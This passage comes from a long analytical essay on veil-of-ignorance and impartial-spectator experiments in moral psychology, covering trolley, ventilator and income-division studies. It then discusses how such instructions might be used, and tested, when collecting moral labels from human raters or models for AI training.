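People's own circumstances can also influence how they judge as outsiders. In a Norwegian experiment that Almås and colleagues summarise, 15-year-olds from families with low income and education were more likely than others to divide two strangers' earnings equally, although they had nothing to gain from the decision. They may have learned something about disadvantage that other teenagers had not, or they may have sided with people like themselves, as Aguiar's involved spectators did. Paying spectators a fixed fee does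 not distinguish between these explanations.

### Asking someone with a stake to be neutral

Since real outsiders disagree, an impartial-spectator instruction could at best make people with a stake judge as outsiders would. Suppose people dividing $100 with a stranger keep $70, while outsiders on average would give each person $50. An instruction that led people to keep $60 instead would remove half the bias. The test therefore needs three groups: people with a stake and no instruction, people with a stake and the instruction, and real outsiders. Without the outsiders, a researcher could not tell whether the instruction had corrected a bias or made people unusually generous.

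Konow's *The Moral High Ground* (2008) used a similar design, but varied the kind of information people received instead of instructing them to be neutral. It asked outsiders and stakeholders to judge real policy issues. The outsiders' judgments showed no bias. Relevant information reduced the stakeholders' bias to an insignificant level, while irrelevant information reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Relevant information also brought people closer to agreement.

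This suggests that people can correct for their own interests without a veil. But in Konow's work, as Aguiar and colleagues explain, information counts as "relevant" if it significantly changes the average judgment of spectators. An experimenter therefore needs real outsiders to identify the facts that will help everyone else judge impartially. The finding also seems to conflict with the mock lawsuits, where both sides read the same detailed case materials and still came to believe what suited them. Perhaps a long file gives people more to select from than a few decisive facts do.

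In the mock lawsuits, warning people about bias did not help, but having them list the weaknesses in their own case did. Telling people to "be impartial" resembles the warning, since those who already believe they are fair have no reason to change their answer. Asking them to write down what an outsider would say against their claim would probably do more, although this is an inference from a different task.

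Asking people to imagine each person's position in turn gives them a specific task, but the self-driving car experiment with reversed odds suggests that this does not by itself have the same effect as a veil of ignorance. It can still serve the aim of neutrality, because a person can understand everyone's position without concluding that the option with the greatest total benefit should be chosen.

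Researchers still have to decide which standpoint is right for a question of justice. Bruner and Lindauer (2020), in *The varieties of impartiality, or, would an egalitarian endorse the veil?*, examine this neglected choice between competing descriptions of the original position. They note that earlier laboratory work had shown that the exact circumstances of choice significantly affect which social arrangements people endorse. Someone who wants to reward effort might therefore reject a veil that hides effort, and someone who wants equality might prefer whichever procedure produces more of it. If people choose a standpoint for the answer they expect from it, their support for that standpoint is not independent evidence that the answer is fair.

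## Is the shift a correction or a change of moral theory?

Someone who approves of pushing the stranger only after imagining an equal chance of being each of the six people may have overcome a bias. They may instead have absorbed a moral theory, because the exercise directs attention to the chances of survival and away from the act of pushing. Huang and colleagues would have found the same percentages in either case, so deciding between these interpretations requires philosophical argument and evidence about what else people believe when they accept such sacrifices.

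### From impartial thinking to the larger total

Greene, Huang and Bazerman (2022), in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by how good the results are. Utilitarianism belongs to this family. In steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Good moral judgments are impartial.
2. Reasoning from behind a veil makes people more impartial.
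3. The same reasoning moves people towards the aggregate-welfare choice.
4. So impartiality favours that choice, and the theories that recommend it gain support.

Few people would dispute the first step, and the dilemma experiments support the third. The second is less secure, because participants had no stake in the footbridge case and so had no selfish bias to overcome. If the veil corrected an error there, it was a different kind, perhaps the one Greene proposed in 2008. As Paulo and Pölzler recount, he argued that people refuse to push because they recoil from harming someone up close, that closeness makes no moral difference, and that such refusals are therefore unlikely to reflect the moral truth. But people who refuse to push can reply that they object to using a man's body to stop the trolley, however far away he is. Calling their reaction an error assumes that this objection has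 no moral importance, which is what the two sides disagree about.

The fourth step also has a gap, because giving people equal odds of being anyone affected already builds Harsanyi's averaging into the veil-of-ignorance question. The step would be better supported if people who judged impartially without any lottery also favoured the larger total. When dividing money, they often don't. Most American and Norwegian spectators rewarded productivity instead.

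### Hare's suitcases

The philosopher Caspar Hare reaches a similar conclusion without surveys. His 2013 book, *The Limits of Kindness*, starts from the modest idea that a decent person has some reason to prefer that others fare better, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. That idea settles little when people's interests conflict. In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Hare (2016) considers cases where they don't conflict and argues that one should do what is best in expectation for everyone, even if a moral rule seems to forbid it.

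Kowalczyk (2022), in *People in Suitcases*, gives a small version of Hare's main example. Three people are inside three suitcases, two in the path of a trolley and one on a footbridge. Somebody has just shuffled the suitcases, so nobody knows who is where. This ignorance is real, whereas participants in the experiments only imagine it. Pushing a lever would topple the suitcase on the bridge, killing the person inside and stopping the trolley. Each person has a 2/3 chance of living if the lever is pushed and a 1/3 chance if it isn't, so all three would want it pushed for their own sake.

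Someone who believes in a constraint against killing can still refuse to push the lever. Hare answers by splitting the group decision into decisions about individuals. In Kowalczyk's version, a second trolley is heading for a second set of suitcases, which contain only sand. Each of three buttons moves one person to the matching place on the second track. Pressing any button also topples the suitcase on the second footbridge, which stops the second trolley. Button *a* therefore raises A's chance of living from 1/3 to 2/3 and makes no difference to B or C. The other buttons do the same for B and C. If it is right to press each button for the sake of the one person it affects, it is right to press all three, which has the same result as pushing the lever.

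Kowalczyk thinks this moves too fast. Suppose that anyone who presses *a* will go on to press *b* and *c*, and anyone who leaves *a* alone will press nothing. Pressing *a* then decides the matter for all three people, and a believer in the constraint can refuse for the same reason as before. Kowalczyk's repair is to compare the options in pairs. Pressing *a* beats pressing nothing, since it helps A and affects nobody else. Adding *b* is better still, and so is adding *c*. Anyone who accepts all this but would rather press nothing than all three has preferences that run in a circle:

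$$\text{none} \prec a \prec ab \prec abc \prec \text{none}$$

Kowalczyk then describes a timer that offers these options one after another, and shows that a person with such preferences ends up inflicting a pointless trauma on somebody. Someone who accepts the constraint can avoid this result by rejecting one of the pairwise steps, for example by refusing to press *c* even though pressing it affects only C and doubles C's chance of living. That position is uncomfortable, though perhaps not for someone who thinks nobody may gamble with C's life without asking C.

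### Six people or six possible futures

According to Weithman, Rawls objected that utilitarians take a rule that suits one person's life and apply it across different people. A patient who endures a painful operation for ten healthy years gets to live those years, but the stranger who dies on the track gets nothing in return. An equal-odds veil hides this difference by turning six people into six possible futures of a single chooser. Rawls also accused utilitarians of mistaking impersonality for impartiality. Steuwer, in a London School of Economics dissertation, argues that respecting people's separateness means considering each person's point of view separately. From the stranger's point of view, he dies if the bystander pushes him and lives otherwise.

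Buchak hoped to answer Rawls's objection by giving more weight to the worse-off. On her account, someone who decides for others should assume that those people are as cautious as is reasonable, unless they are known to feel differently. This protects the lowest earners when the choice is about incomes, but it does not protect the stranger, because caution makes no difference when the only outcomes are living and dying.

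A bolder reply is to deny that the boundary between lives matters very much. In *The ethics of morphing*, Hare (2009) defends weighing one person's losses against another's gains. He uses sequences of possible situations in which one person gradually turns into another. Anyone who accepts such trade-offs within a life but not between lives has to say where in the sequence the trade-offs become unacceptable. That is hard, but many distinctions are worth drawing even though they have no sharp border.

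Rights, promises and past conduct also drop out of the veiled question. Suppose the bystander had promised the stranger that the bridge was safe, or the five had released the trolley themselves for a bet. Both facts seem relevant to whether pushing him is wrong, and neither changes the odds. One could try to put such things back by describing the outcomes more fully. Perhaps dying from the push is worse for the victim than dying in an accident. (Kowalczyk notes that the philosopher Thomas Nagel thought deliberate killing no worse for the victim, while Judith Jarvis Thomson thought some such deaths were worse.) If living is worth 1, an accidental death 0 and death from the push −*k*, a self-interested chooser behind the veil still wants the push whenever

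$$\tfrac{5}{6} - \tfrac{k}{6} > \tfrac{1}{6}, \quad \text{that is, whenever } k < 4$$

The chooser would turn down the push only if it added a harm four times as great as the loss of life itself, and hardly anyone believes it does. So a person who thinks the stranger has a right not to be pushed must mean something other than protection from an especially bad death, and adjusting the values can't capture it. The two-stage design at least lets participants bring such rights back in.

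### The stranger was always on the bridge

In the ordinary footbridge case, nobody has been shuffled, and the stranger's 1 in 6 chance exists only in the participant's imagination. Even if Hare is right about the suitcases, then, his argument does not settle whether to push a man whom everyone can see. Setiya argues in *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights* (2020) that ignorance of who will die affects the ethics of killing. Kowalczyk compares the main positions.

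| View | Nobody knows who is on the bridge | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint against killing (Kowalczyk's conclusion) | Push | Push |
| Hare | Push | Either is permissible |
| Thomson in 1990 | Push | Don't push |
| Setiya | Either is permissible | Don't push |
| Constraint always applies | Don't push | Don't push |

Participants in the 2019 experiments judged only whether pushing was acceptable. Hare and a utilitarian would both say it is, although only the utilitarian thinks the bystander must push. More approval therefore doesn't show that people have become utilitarians.

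Kowalczyk argues that the positions in the middle three rows are unstable. Suppose someone must push a rusty lever from noon until the trolley arrives at 13:15, and at 13:00 everyone learns who is in which suitcase. A person who accepts the push only while identities are hidden will start at noon and stop at 13:00. The two people on the track will still die, and the person on the bridge will have been terrified for nothing. The political theorist Brian Barry had objected that a hypothetical choice made in ignorance is irrelevant to a real choice made with full knowledge. Kowalczyk answers that the need to act consistently over time connects the two. This answer works for someone who really was ignorant at noon, but a bystander who could see the stranger all along has no earlier decision to keep to.

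Thomson held in 1990 that one may kill one person to save more if doing so was once to the advantage of everyone in the group, and the only change since then is that they have learned who will die. Her exception allows the push at 13:00 but not in the ordinary case, where the stranger never had a share in the gamble. Kowalczyk objects that it makes the distant past matter too much. Suppose someone foresaw in 1990 that A, B and C would be at the footbridge in 2020. Whether pushing is permissible in 2020 would then depend on whether the prediction had included who would be on the bridge. And if one may look back as far as one likes, almost any victim might once have stood to gain from a rule that permits killing him.

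Benefiting someone also justifies an act less than their consent does. Giving a blood transfusion to a Jehovah's Witness who has refused it may improve the patient's chance of survival and still wrong them. Kowalczyk replies that the loss of autonomy is itself a harm, so the transfusion may not benefit the patient overall. The case for pushing would be much stronger if the six people had agreed beforehand to a rule of saving the larger number, but participants who imagine being the stranger have not agreed to anything on his behalf.

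Defenders of the veil can instead apply it to policies that cover many cases. Hospitals and car makers set rules before they know whom the rules will hurt, so future patients and pedestrians face real uncertainty. This defence is most convincing where risks fall evenly, which they often do not. A rule that lets bystanders use a large person's body to stop a trolley endangers large people, and a new rule favouring younger patients comes too late to benefit someone who is already 65. Weithman raises another difficulty with applying the veil to whole societies. To use equal odds, the choosers would have to know how many people each principle of justice would place in each social class, which depends partly on the wages people demand for necessary jobs. He doubts that anyone could know this.

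### Two tests for a veil

Paulo and Pölzler suggest deciding whether to trust a veil by checking that it is effective and robust. A veil is effective if it weakens the link between people's traits and their verdicts, and if researchers can rule out explanations for this other than impartiality. For instance, if poorer people favour equal incomes and richer people don't, that difference should shrink behind the veil. A veil is robust if people reach the same verdict when irrelevant details change, such as the order of the questions or whether the text describes saving four people or killing one.

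Ordinary moral judgments often fail the second test. People answer the footbridge question differently if they have already seen the switch version, and professional philosophers are prone to such order effects too. It would therefore be unfair to expect veiled judgments to be perfectly stable. They need only vary less than ordinary ones, but Paulo and Pölzler knew of no research on this in 2020.

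In Huang and colleagues' ventilator experiment, the veil was effective in closing most of the age gap in approval, though greater impartiality may not be the only reason. Both ventilator studies used the same scenario, so they don't test whether the effect holds in others.

Bruno's self-driving car studies are a poor test of effectiveness. The researchers invented the roles, so participants who did not know theirs had no role of their own to favour. Naming the roles had a clear effect on people's choices in only one of the two studies, so the results on robustness are mixed. That effect counts as a failure of robustness only if the names are irrelevant, and someone who thinks a car should give its passenger special protection will say that people needed to know them.

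A veil could also pass both tests and still be wrong. The rules "always save more people" and "never kill anyone" each give every person the same verdict whatever their age or income. Both are therefore perfectly effective and robust, but they give opposite verdicts on the footbridge case.

### Accepting a sacrifice and caring about strangers

If approving of the push expressed impartial concern, people who approve should also care more about distant strangers than other people do. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) tested this in four online surveys of Americans, reported in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*. Participants judged sacrificial dilemmas, including the footbridge, and answered questions about their other attitudes. None of the surveys used a veil.

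| Study | People | Attitude or choice | Correlation with accepting the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | Callous and selfish attitudes ("primary psychopathy") | 0.29 |
| 1 | 194 | Finding dishonesty at work acceptable | 0.25 |
| 2 | 283 | Identifying with all humanity | −0.10, not significant |
| 2 | 283 | Giving an imagined $100 bonus to charity | −0.12 |
| 3 | 190 | Belief in duties to the foreign poor and future generations | 0.01, not significant |
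| 4 | 232 | Condemning choices that put oneself, family or country first | 0.04, not significant |

The scenarios in the fourth study made the larger benefit explicit. In one, a man saves his mother instead of a peace negotiator. In another, a man donates to a charity in his own country when a foreign one would save more lives. Participants who condemned favouring family or country also tended to condemn favouring oneself (a correlation of 0.35), but neither attitude was associated with greater approval of sacrificing others once the researchers controlled for psychopathy.

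In the second study, the negative correlation with giving was stronger in dilemmas where the sacrifice would also save the participant. It was −0.18 in these dilemmas, which made up half of the total, and only −0.04 in those where the sacrifice would save just other people. Participants also accepted a sacrifice more readily when it would save them too. A veiled question likewise gives the participant something to gain from the sacrifice.

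These surveys rule out a strong link better than a weak one. With 190 people, a measured correlation of 0.01 is compatible with a true one of about 0.15. The third study also measured duties to strangers with only four questions, and such a rough measure would make any real link look smaller. In the fourth study, participants could give away part of a real $1 bonus, but 41% gave nothing and the amounts did not correlate with either kind of judgment.

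*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that separately measures willingness to harm some people for the greater good ("instrumental harm") and equal concern for everyone's well-being ("impartial beneficence"). In the general public, the two attitudes were independent. People who had more empathy and identified more with humanity as a whole scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. Among moral philosophers, the two attitudes were closely associated. A philosopher who starts from equal concern and accepts no other moral rule also has to accept harming some people for the greater good, but most people have never connected the two attitudes.

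More sacrificial choices are therefore weak evidence of more impartiality. The surveys compare different people, though, whereas the veil experiments changed the judgments of randomly assigned groups. A callous person and someone who has just worked through the veil may approve of the same push for different reasons. The 2019 charity experiment is more useful here than the footbridge case, because choosing the Indian charity requires the same concern for foreigners that Kahane's team measured. Researchers could test for this concern directly by giving people the footbridge exercise and then the Oxford questionnaire. If the exercise makes people more impartial, their scores for impartial beneficence should rise. If it only makes them readier to sacrifice someone, only their scores for instrumental harm should rise.

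### What impartiality leaves open

If people change their verdict because they no longer know which side they are on, their original verdict depended on their stake in the outcome. Given the ventilator results, this probably happened to many older participants. They have reason to reconsider, whatever moral theory they hold, but they cannot work out which verdict is right just from learning that their original one was biased.

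Harsanyi, Buchak and Rawls all describe impartial choosers but reach three different principles. The principle people choose also depends on the options they are given. *Decisions behind the veil* reports an experiment that added Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity to the usual options. Participants widely supported both that principle and utilitarianism, but gave utilitarianism strict priority. The students who chose a floor constraint in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments could not have shown support for equal opportunity because it was not among their options.

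A veil of ignorance therefore cannot by itself settle whether to maximize total welfare, guarantee everyone a minimum or respect rights. Someone with no personal stake may refuse to push the stranger even while granting that all six people would have wanted the push before they knew their places. If she thinks he has a right not to be used to stop the trolley, changing her mind would take an argument about that right.

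## Using the instructions to collect moral labels for AI training

Developers teach models to handle moral questions partly by training them on verdicts from people or other models. Asking for those verdicts from behind a veil of ignorance would change some of them, as the dilemma experiments showed. But none of the veil or spectator experiments included training a model on the answers, so any advice about using the instructions to collect training labels is inferred from survey responses.

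### Where labels come from and who has a stake

People supply many of the labels. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested models on three collections of human moral judgments. Norm Bank contains crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations. For MoralChoice, annotators read short scenarios with two possible actions and marked whether each action broke any of ten common moral rules, such as "Do not kill". The third comes from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where users describe conflicts from their own lives and other users say who was in the wrong.

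AI models also supply labels by applying a developer's written principles. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model, Claude, and Anthropic calls it a crucial part of its training process. Claude itself uses the document to construct synthetic training data, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. If a model also grades answers against such a document, its grade for an answer that takes a moral position is a moral label.

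Most human raters have nothing at stake in the cases they judge, so telling them to judge as impartial spectators should change little. Someone in Leeds who reads about a quarrel over a wedding in Ohio is already a spectator. The exceptions are cases that affect a group the rater belongs to, such as the ventilator case, which divided old and young, and the emissions question, which divided Americans and Chinese. Political cases, such as whether protesters may block a road, probably divide raters in a similar way. People who answer surveys about self-driving cars also have a stake, because almost all of them are sometimes pedestrians. Weidinger and colleagues cite the best known of these surveys, the Moral Machine, as an attempt to guide machines by public intuition.

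Using an AI assistant can also give a rater a stake. Suppose a man asks an assistant to write a message to pressure his sister into lending him money, and a rater has to judge whether it should. A rater who uses an assistant every day may find it easier to imagine being the brother than the sister. In conflicts like this, Anthropic wants Claude to act like a contractor who builds what clients ask for but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people.

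On the Reddit forum, the person with the most at stake writes the item. Narrators choose which facts to include, and most presumably want readers to take their side. The commenters are outsiders, but they hear only one account. Instructions to the commenters cannot restore what the narrator left out, so a developer worried about this bias would do better to get the other person's version.

The MoralChoice annotators' task already limits how much a personal stake can affect their labels, because whether an action breaks the rule against killing doesn't depend on which party the annotator might have been. A veil of ignorance would be more relevant to the question of which action to choose.

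### One repair and ten tenants

A made-up case shows how each instruction affects an ordinary item. A housing manager has promised Ruth that an engineer will mend the heating in her flat on Friday, so she has turned down a friend's spare room. On Friday morning, the boiler that heats nine other flats, each with one tenant, breaks down. The engineer has time for only one job before Monday. Anyone left without heating will have a miserable weekend but no lasting harm. May the manager send the engineer to the boiler?

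A rater who gets the plain question has all of these facts and decides how much each one matters. One rater may say that a promise should be kept, while another may say that Ruth would understand.

In the two-stage design, the rater first imagines having a 1 in 10 chance of being each tenant and says what they would want the manager to do, purely for their own sake. In that position, they would have a 90% chance of a warm weekend if the manager breaks the promise and a 10% chance if the manager keeps it. They then answer the plain question.

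Under the spectator instruction, the rater still knows all the facts about the tenants. A rater who is a landlord, or who has spent a winter waiting for repairs, might have a bias to set aside.

| Fact | Plain question | Self-interested question behind the veil | Spectator instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tenants need the boiler and one needs the other repair | Kept | Kept, as the odds | Kept |
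| The manager promised Ruth | Kept | Dropped, unless a broken promise makes her weekend worse | Kept |
| Ruth turned down a spare room | Kept | Kept, as a worse outcome for Ruth | Kept |
| The manager has let Ruth down before | Kept | Dropped, unless it makes her feel worse this time | Kept |
| The rater is a landlord | May sway the verdict | Should have no influence | The rater tries to ignore it |

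Behind the veil, the promise matters only through how bad it feels to be let down. Let a cold weekend cost a tenant 1 unit, and let *k* be the extra cost to Ruth of the broken promise, including the lost spare room. A self-interested rater wants the manager to break the promise whenever

$$\frac{1+k}{10} < \frac{9}{10}, \quad \text{that is, whenever } k < 8$$

The rater would want the manager to keep the promise only if being let down were eight times as bad as the cold weekend itself. Hardly anyone would rate it that badly, so nearly every rater who follows the instruction will choose the boiler. A rater who thinks the manager owes Ruth the repair can't say so until the moral question, right after answering a version of the case in which the promise hardly mattered.

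### What the item writer decides

Whoever writes the item has to choose the veil's odds, which the case does not specify, along with the people in the lottery and the outcomes they face. Suppose *k* is 1, so Ruth loses 2 units in total if the promise is broken. The following versions all describe the same manager and promise.

| Version of the item | Expected cost if the manager breaks the promise | Expected cost if the manager keeps it | Better for the chooser |
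|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of being each of the ten tenants | 0.20 | 0.90 | Break it |
| Even chance of being Ruth or one of the nine | 1.00 | 0.50 | Keep it |
| Equal chance of being each of 100 tenants, 90 of whom would trust the manager less | 0.11 | 0.09 | Keep it |
| Equal chance of being each of the ten, but the nine have only lukewarm radiators | 0.20 | 0.18 | Keep it |

In the version with 100 tenants, 90 have working heating this weekend but lose 0.1 units each if they can no longer rely on the manager's word. Many people think promises matter because everyone depends on them. Restricting the lottery to the other ten tenants, which seems natural because nothing happens to the 90 on Friday, excludes that reason before a rater sees the item.

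In the last row, the nine tenants each lose 0.2 units instead of 1. Once losses differ in size, a rater's attitude to risk also matters, as it did with incomes. If a cold weekend might put Ruth in hospital, a cautious rater could want the manager to keep the promise even where choosing the boiler gives a better average outcome.

An item writer can hide such choices without meaning to. The instruction "Imagine you could be any of the tenants" leaves raters to work out the odds, and some will count ten people while others count two roles. The self-driving car studies had this problem. If two raters give different labels, the developer cannot tell whether they disagree about promises or assumed different odds.

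The developer must also decide which answer to record. In the larger ventilator study, 53% of people asked the plain question approved of saving the younger patient. In the veil group, 77% first said they wanted this for themselves, and 61% then approved of it morally. If a developer drew five raters at random from people with these approval rates and stored the majority answer, the label would favour the younger patient in about 56% of panels asked the plain question. The figure would be about 70% for the veil group's moral answers, and about 92% if the developer stored their selfish answers by mistake.

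With very large panels, all three would produce the same label, because each percentage is above half. The developer would then miss a difference of 24 points. Storing the share of raters who gave each verdict preserves that difference, along with the views of the minority who thought the older patient should keep the ventilator.

### Cases that do not fit a lottery

Some moral questions involve no conflict over who gains and who loses. Anthropic says that Claude should not tell even white lies, such as saying you love a gift you dislike. A rater who has an even chance of being the giver or the recipient will often prefer the lie because it spares both people an awkward moment. Some givers would rather hear the truth, but a rater who thinks lying is wrong even when it pleases everyone involved cannot say so when asked only what they would want for themselves. A developer with a rule against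 white lies that used those answers as labels would be training its model to break the rule.

Promises to the dead are even harder. If a woman promised her late brother that she would keep his letters private, and publishing them would please his readers, the lottery includes many readers and perhaps the woman herself. Adding the brother means asking raters to imagine an outcome for someone who will never experience it. Anthropic mentions a more ordinary case, in which a person keeps a promise even though circumstances have changed, because they value being someone who keeps their word. A lottery among those who receive benefits leaves out that value, which belongs to the person who made the promise.

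For questions about animals, the item writer must decide whether the rater could turn out to be one of the animals. On a farm with one farmer and 999 hens, an equal-odds veil that includes the hens gives the rater a 99.9% chance of being a hen. If the item writer leaves the hens out, the rater is certain to be the farmer. Either way, the item writer has already decided how much hens count, which is probably what the developer wanted to ask the raters. Raters also have to guess what life in a cage is like for a hen, and their guesses will vary a great deal. Developers can't drop such items if they want a model to handle these questions, and Anthropic lists the welfare of animals and all sentient beings among the values Claude has to weigh.

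A similar problem arises when a choice affects how many people will exist in the future. Suppose a cautious policy leads to 10 people with a welfare of 8 each, and an expansive policy leads to 20 people with a welfare of 5 each. A rater who is certain to be one of the people who exist will prefer the cautious policy, since 8 is better than 5. But if the rater is instead assigned one of 20 places at random, ten of those places belong to people who will never exist under the cautious policy. If never existing counts as 0, a place is worth 4 on average under the cautious policy and 5 under the expansive one, so the rater should prefer the expansive policy. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether possible people should be counted in this way, and a rater paid by the item is unlikely to notice that the wording of the instruction implies an answer.

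The plain question is safer for all of these cases. A spectator instruction does no obvious harm, since it omits none of the facts, but it has little bias to correct unless the rater has a personal stake, for example as a farmer or as someone who has just received an unwanted gift.

### A protocol that could show whether the instructions help

Before relying on the instructions, a developer could test how they affect labels. The following design takes into account the weaknesses of the earlier experiments.

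1. Give all raters the same short test on chances and percentages, and only then assign each of them an instruction at random.
2. Compare the plain question with the two-stage veil, a veil with the odds reversed, and the spectator instruction. Add a version in which raters write down the best objection an outsider could make to their verdict.
3. Mix items on which some raters have a stake with items on which none do.
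4. Keep every plain label. Store each label with the exact instruction that produced it and, after a veil, store the selfish and the moral answers separately.
5. Record raters' age, politics, nationality and use of the product, with their consent.
6. Run part of the study again with neutral names for the options, such as "A" and "B".

The main result to look for is whether verdicts depend less on who gives them. If *G* and *H* are the approval rates in two groups of raters, such as young and old, the instruction reduces the gap between them by

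$$(G_{\text{plain}} - H_{\text{plain}}) - (G_{\text{veil}} - H_{\text{veil}})$$

This comes to about 24 percentage points for the youngest and oldest participants in the ventilator study, with nobody excluded. A developer will need many raters to detect smaller changes. About 735 people are enough to detect a ten-point difference between two instructions. Detecting a ten-point reduction in the gap between two equally large groups takes roughly four times as many, or about 2,900, because the calculation compares four smaller groups. Asking each rater about several items would reduce the number needed, although one person's answers to similar items are not independent.

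Items in which the rater has no personal stake are just as informative, because an instruction that only removes self-interest should not change their labels. If the veil instruction still shifts these labels towards the option with the larger total benefit, it is adding a preference for one moral theory, and the developer should know that before mixing labels collected under the veil with others. If the spectator instruction shifts them, raters are probably responding to its wording. For example, the word "impartial" may make them think they should avoid blaming anyone.

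Neutral wording matters because the veil had no significant effect in the harvesting game once the two rules were called "Principle A" and "Principle B". In the tenant case, "Option A: the engineer goes to Ruth's flat" is neutral, while "break the promise" and "help more people" each favour one side. However, no wording can remove the promise from the story without changing the case.

The label format also needs testing. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, two people sorted models' free-form advice about Reddit conflicts into five verdicts, such as "everyone is at fault" and "no one is at fault", and agreed on 66.1% of the answers. Agreement rose to 88.7% when the researchers merged the verdicts into two, based on whether the narrator was to blame. The sample contained extra ambiguous answers, so agreement on a typical sample may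 be higher. But if people disagree this often about which verdict an answer gives, an eight-point shift after a veil-of-ignorance instruction would be hard to detect with five categories.

To find out whether the labels make a difference to a model, a developer could train two copies of it on the same items, one with plain labels and one with labels given after the veil instruction, and then test both on promises, white lies and other cases that neither had seen. If the veil only removed raters' bias, the copies should differ mainly on cases like the ventilator. If the copy trained on veiled labels also became more likely to choose to break Ruth's promise or push the stranger, it would have learned a general preference for the larger total.

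### What a veil costs

A veiled item takes longer because the rater reads the case twice and answers an extra question. It also confuses more people. In the larger ventilator study, 45% of participants failed the comprehension check with the veil, compared with 13% without it. At those rates, a developer who wants 1,000 labels from people who pass has to pay about 1,820 raters for veiled labels and 1,150 for plain ones. If the veiled version also takes twice as long, it costs more than three times as much.

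Keeping the people who failed would save money and avoid selecting for raters who are good with probabilities. But the data would then include labels from people who did not understand the question. The best remedy is probably a clearer item, with the chances of each outcome in a small table, and a practice case before the paid work begins.

Raters in a labelling project may judge hundreds of cases, whereas participants in the dilemma experiments considered one or a few. After many cases, a rater may stop imagining the lottery and simply choose the larger group. They might then do the same when answering the moral question. A developer could check for this by comparing each rater's early and late answers.

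These drawbacks make it hard to justify using the veil on every item. A cheaper plan is to collect plain labels first, find the items where verdicts depend on raters' age, politics, nationality or use of the product, and use the veil only on those. A gap between groups still doesn't prove self-interest, since older people may know things about being old that younger people don't. The developer should therefore keep the plain labels and store the veiled ones beside them.

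### When the rater is a model

A model has no personal stake for an equal-odds veil to remove, because it is not one of the ten tenants and won't spend the weekend in a cold flat whatever it answers. Telling it that it has a 1 in 10 chance of being Ruth can influence the answer only as text in a prompt. That text may still have an effect, because models learn from human writing and can reproduce both people's biases and their arguments about fairness.

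Cases about AI, such as whether a company may retrain or retire a model against its stated wishes, may be an exception. Anthropic says it is unsure whether Claude has interests that matter morally. Cases about the developer raise a more practical concern, because Anthropic asks Claude to be careful about causing the company legal, financial or reputational harm through its own actions, but not to favour the company's interests otherwise. If Claude grades answers about Anthropic, a developer could check for bias by swapping in another company's name, much as Kriss and colleagues disguised the United States and China.

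Deck and colleagues had AI agents behind a veil choose a principle for dividing income, not judge cases. A brief search found no study that gave models the same moral dilemmas with and without an equal-odds veil, so the best available guide is research on how other prompt changes affect models' verdicts.

Those effects can be large. van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four models 2,939 conflicts posted on the Reddit forum in early 2025, along with rewritten versions that kept the same moral conflict. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about the same share as changed when the models were asked the same thing again. Changing the point of view flipped 24.3%. In one of these versions, someone else told the story and called the original narrator "the main person". The point-of-view rewrites also removed the forum's slang, which may have indicated what sort of verdict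 to give, so the change in point of view probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

The form of the request mattered even more. When the researchers changed only the structure of the prompt, for instance by asking for the explanation before the verdict, verdicts from the structured prompts agreed 67.6% of the time. The sample for this test contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, including cases where nobody was at fault, and verdicts on those cases were the easiest to flip, so agreement might be higher on a typical set of posts. A veil changes both the point of view and the structure of the prompt, so either could explain a change in a model's verdict.

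The extra text in a veiled prompt could itself change a model's answers. Shaw and colleagues put short, irrelevant passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral questions. In clear-cut cases from MoralChoice, unpleasant passages made one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, about 30 percentage points less likely to choose the action that followed moral rules. But compared with a neutral passage, such as one about someone getting ready for work, unpleasant passages lowered that likelihood by no more than 9 points in any model. At least 20 of the 30 points therefore came from adding a passage at all, rather than from its unpleasantness. Most of the models in this study were very small, and larger ones may be steadier. Even so, a difference between answers to a long veiled prompt and a short plain one should not be credited to impartiality.

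An instruction to judge independently made AI models less responsive to both good and bad advice, without making them better at telling the two apart. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, and measured how often the models switched. On factual questions, strong pressure towards the right answer corrected 40.2% of mistakes, while pressure towards the wrong answer overturned 31.8% of correct answers. On moral questions the two figures were almost identical, at 36.8% and 37.1%. The researchers then told the models to judge independently of outside consensus, the closest this research comes to a spectator instruction. This reduced both kinds of switching by nearly the same amount.

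One weakness in the moral half of this result is that, before any pressure, the models chose the "correct" moral answer 50.3% of the time, which is about chance. If their verdicts were unrelated to the benchmark's labels, we would expect them to switch equally often under pressure towards those labels and pressure away from them. The low score may come from how the researchers turned the cases into two-option questions. It doesn't account for the effect of the independence instruction, but it makes "good advice" and "bad advice" hard to tell apart on these items.

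A more capable model won't necessarily give labels closer to what people think. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) used a questionnaire based on Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgment rests on several concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. Models differed from one another and from a nationally representative sample of people, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. A veil of ignorance cannot fix this, because the gap doesn't come from anyone's personal stake in the outcome. A developer who uses one model to grade answers will pass its outlook on to the models trained on those grades, with or without the veil.

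Testing a veil on models is at least cheap, since a developer can run every version of an item many times. A fair test of the tenant case would include these prompts:

- the plain question, repeated to measure how often the model disagrees with itself
- the plain question after a neutral passage as long as the veiled one
- the two-stage veil, with equal odds and with the odds reversed
- the spectator instruction in several different wordings

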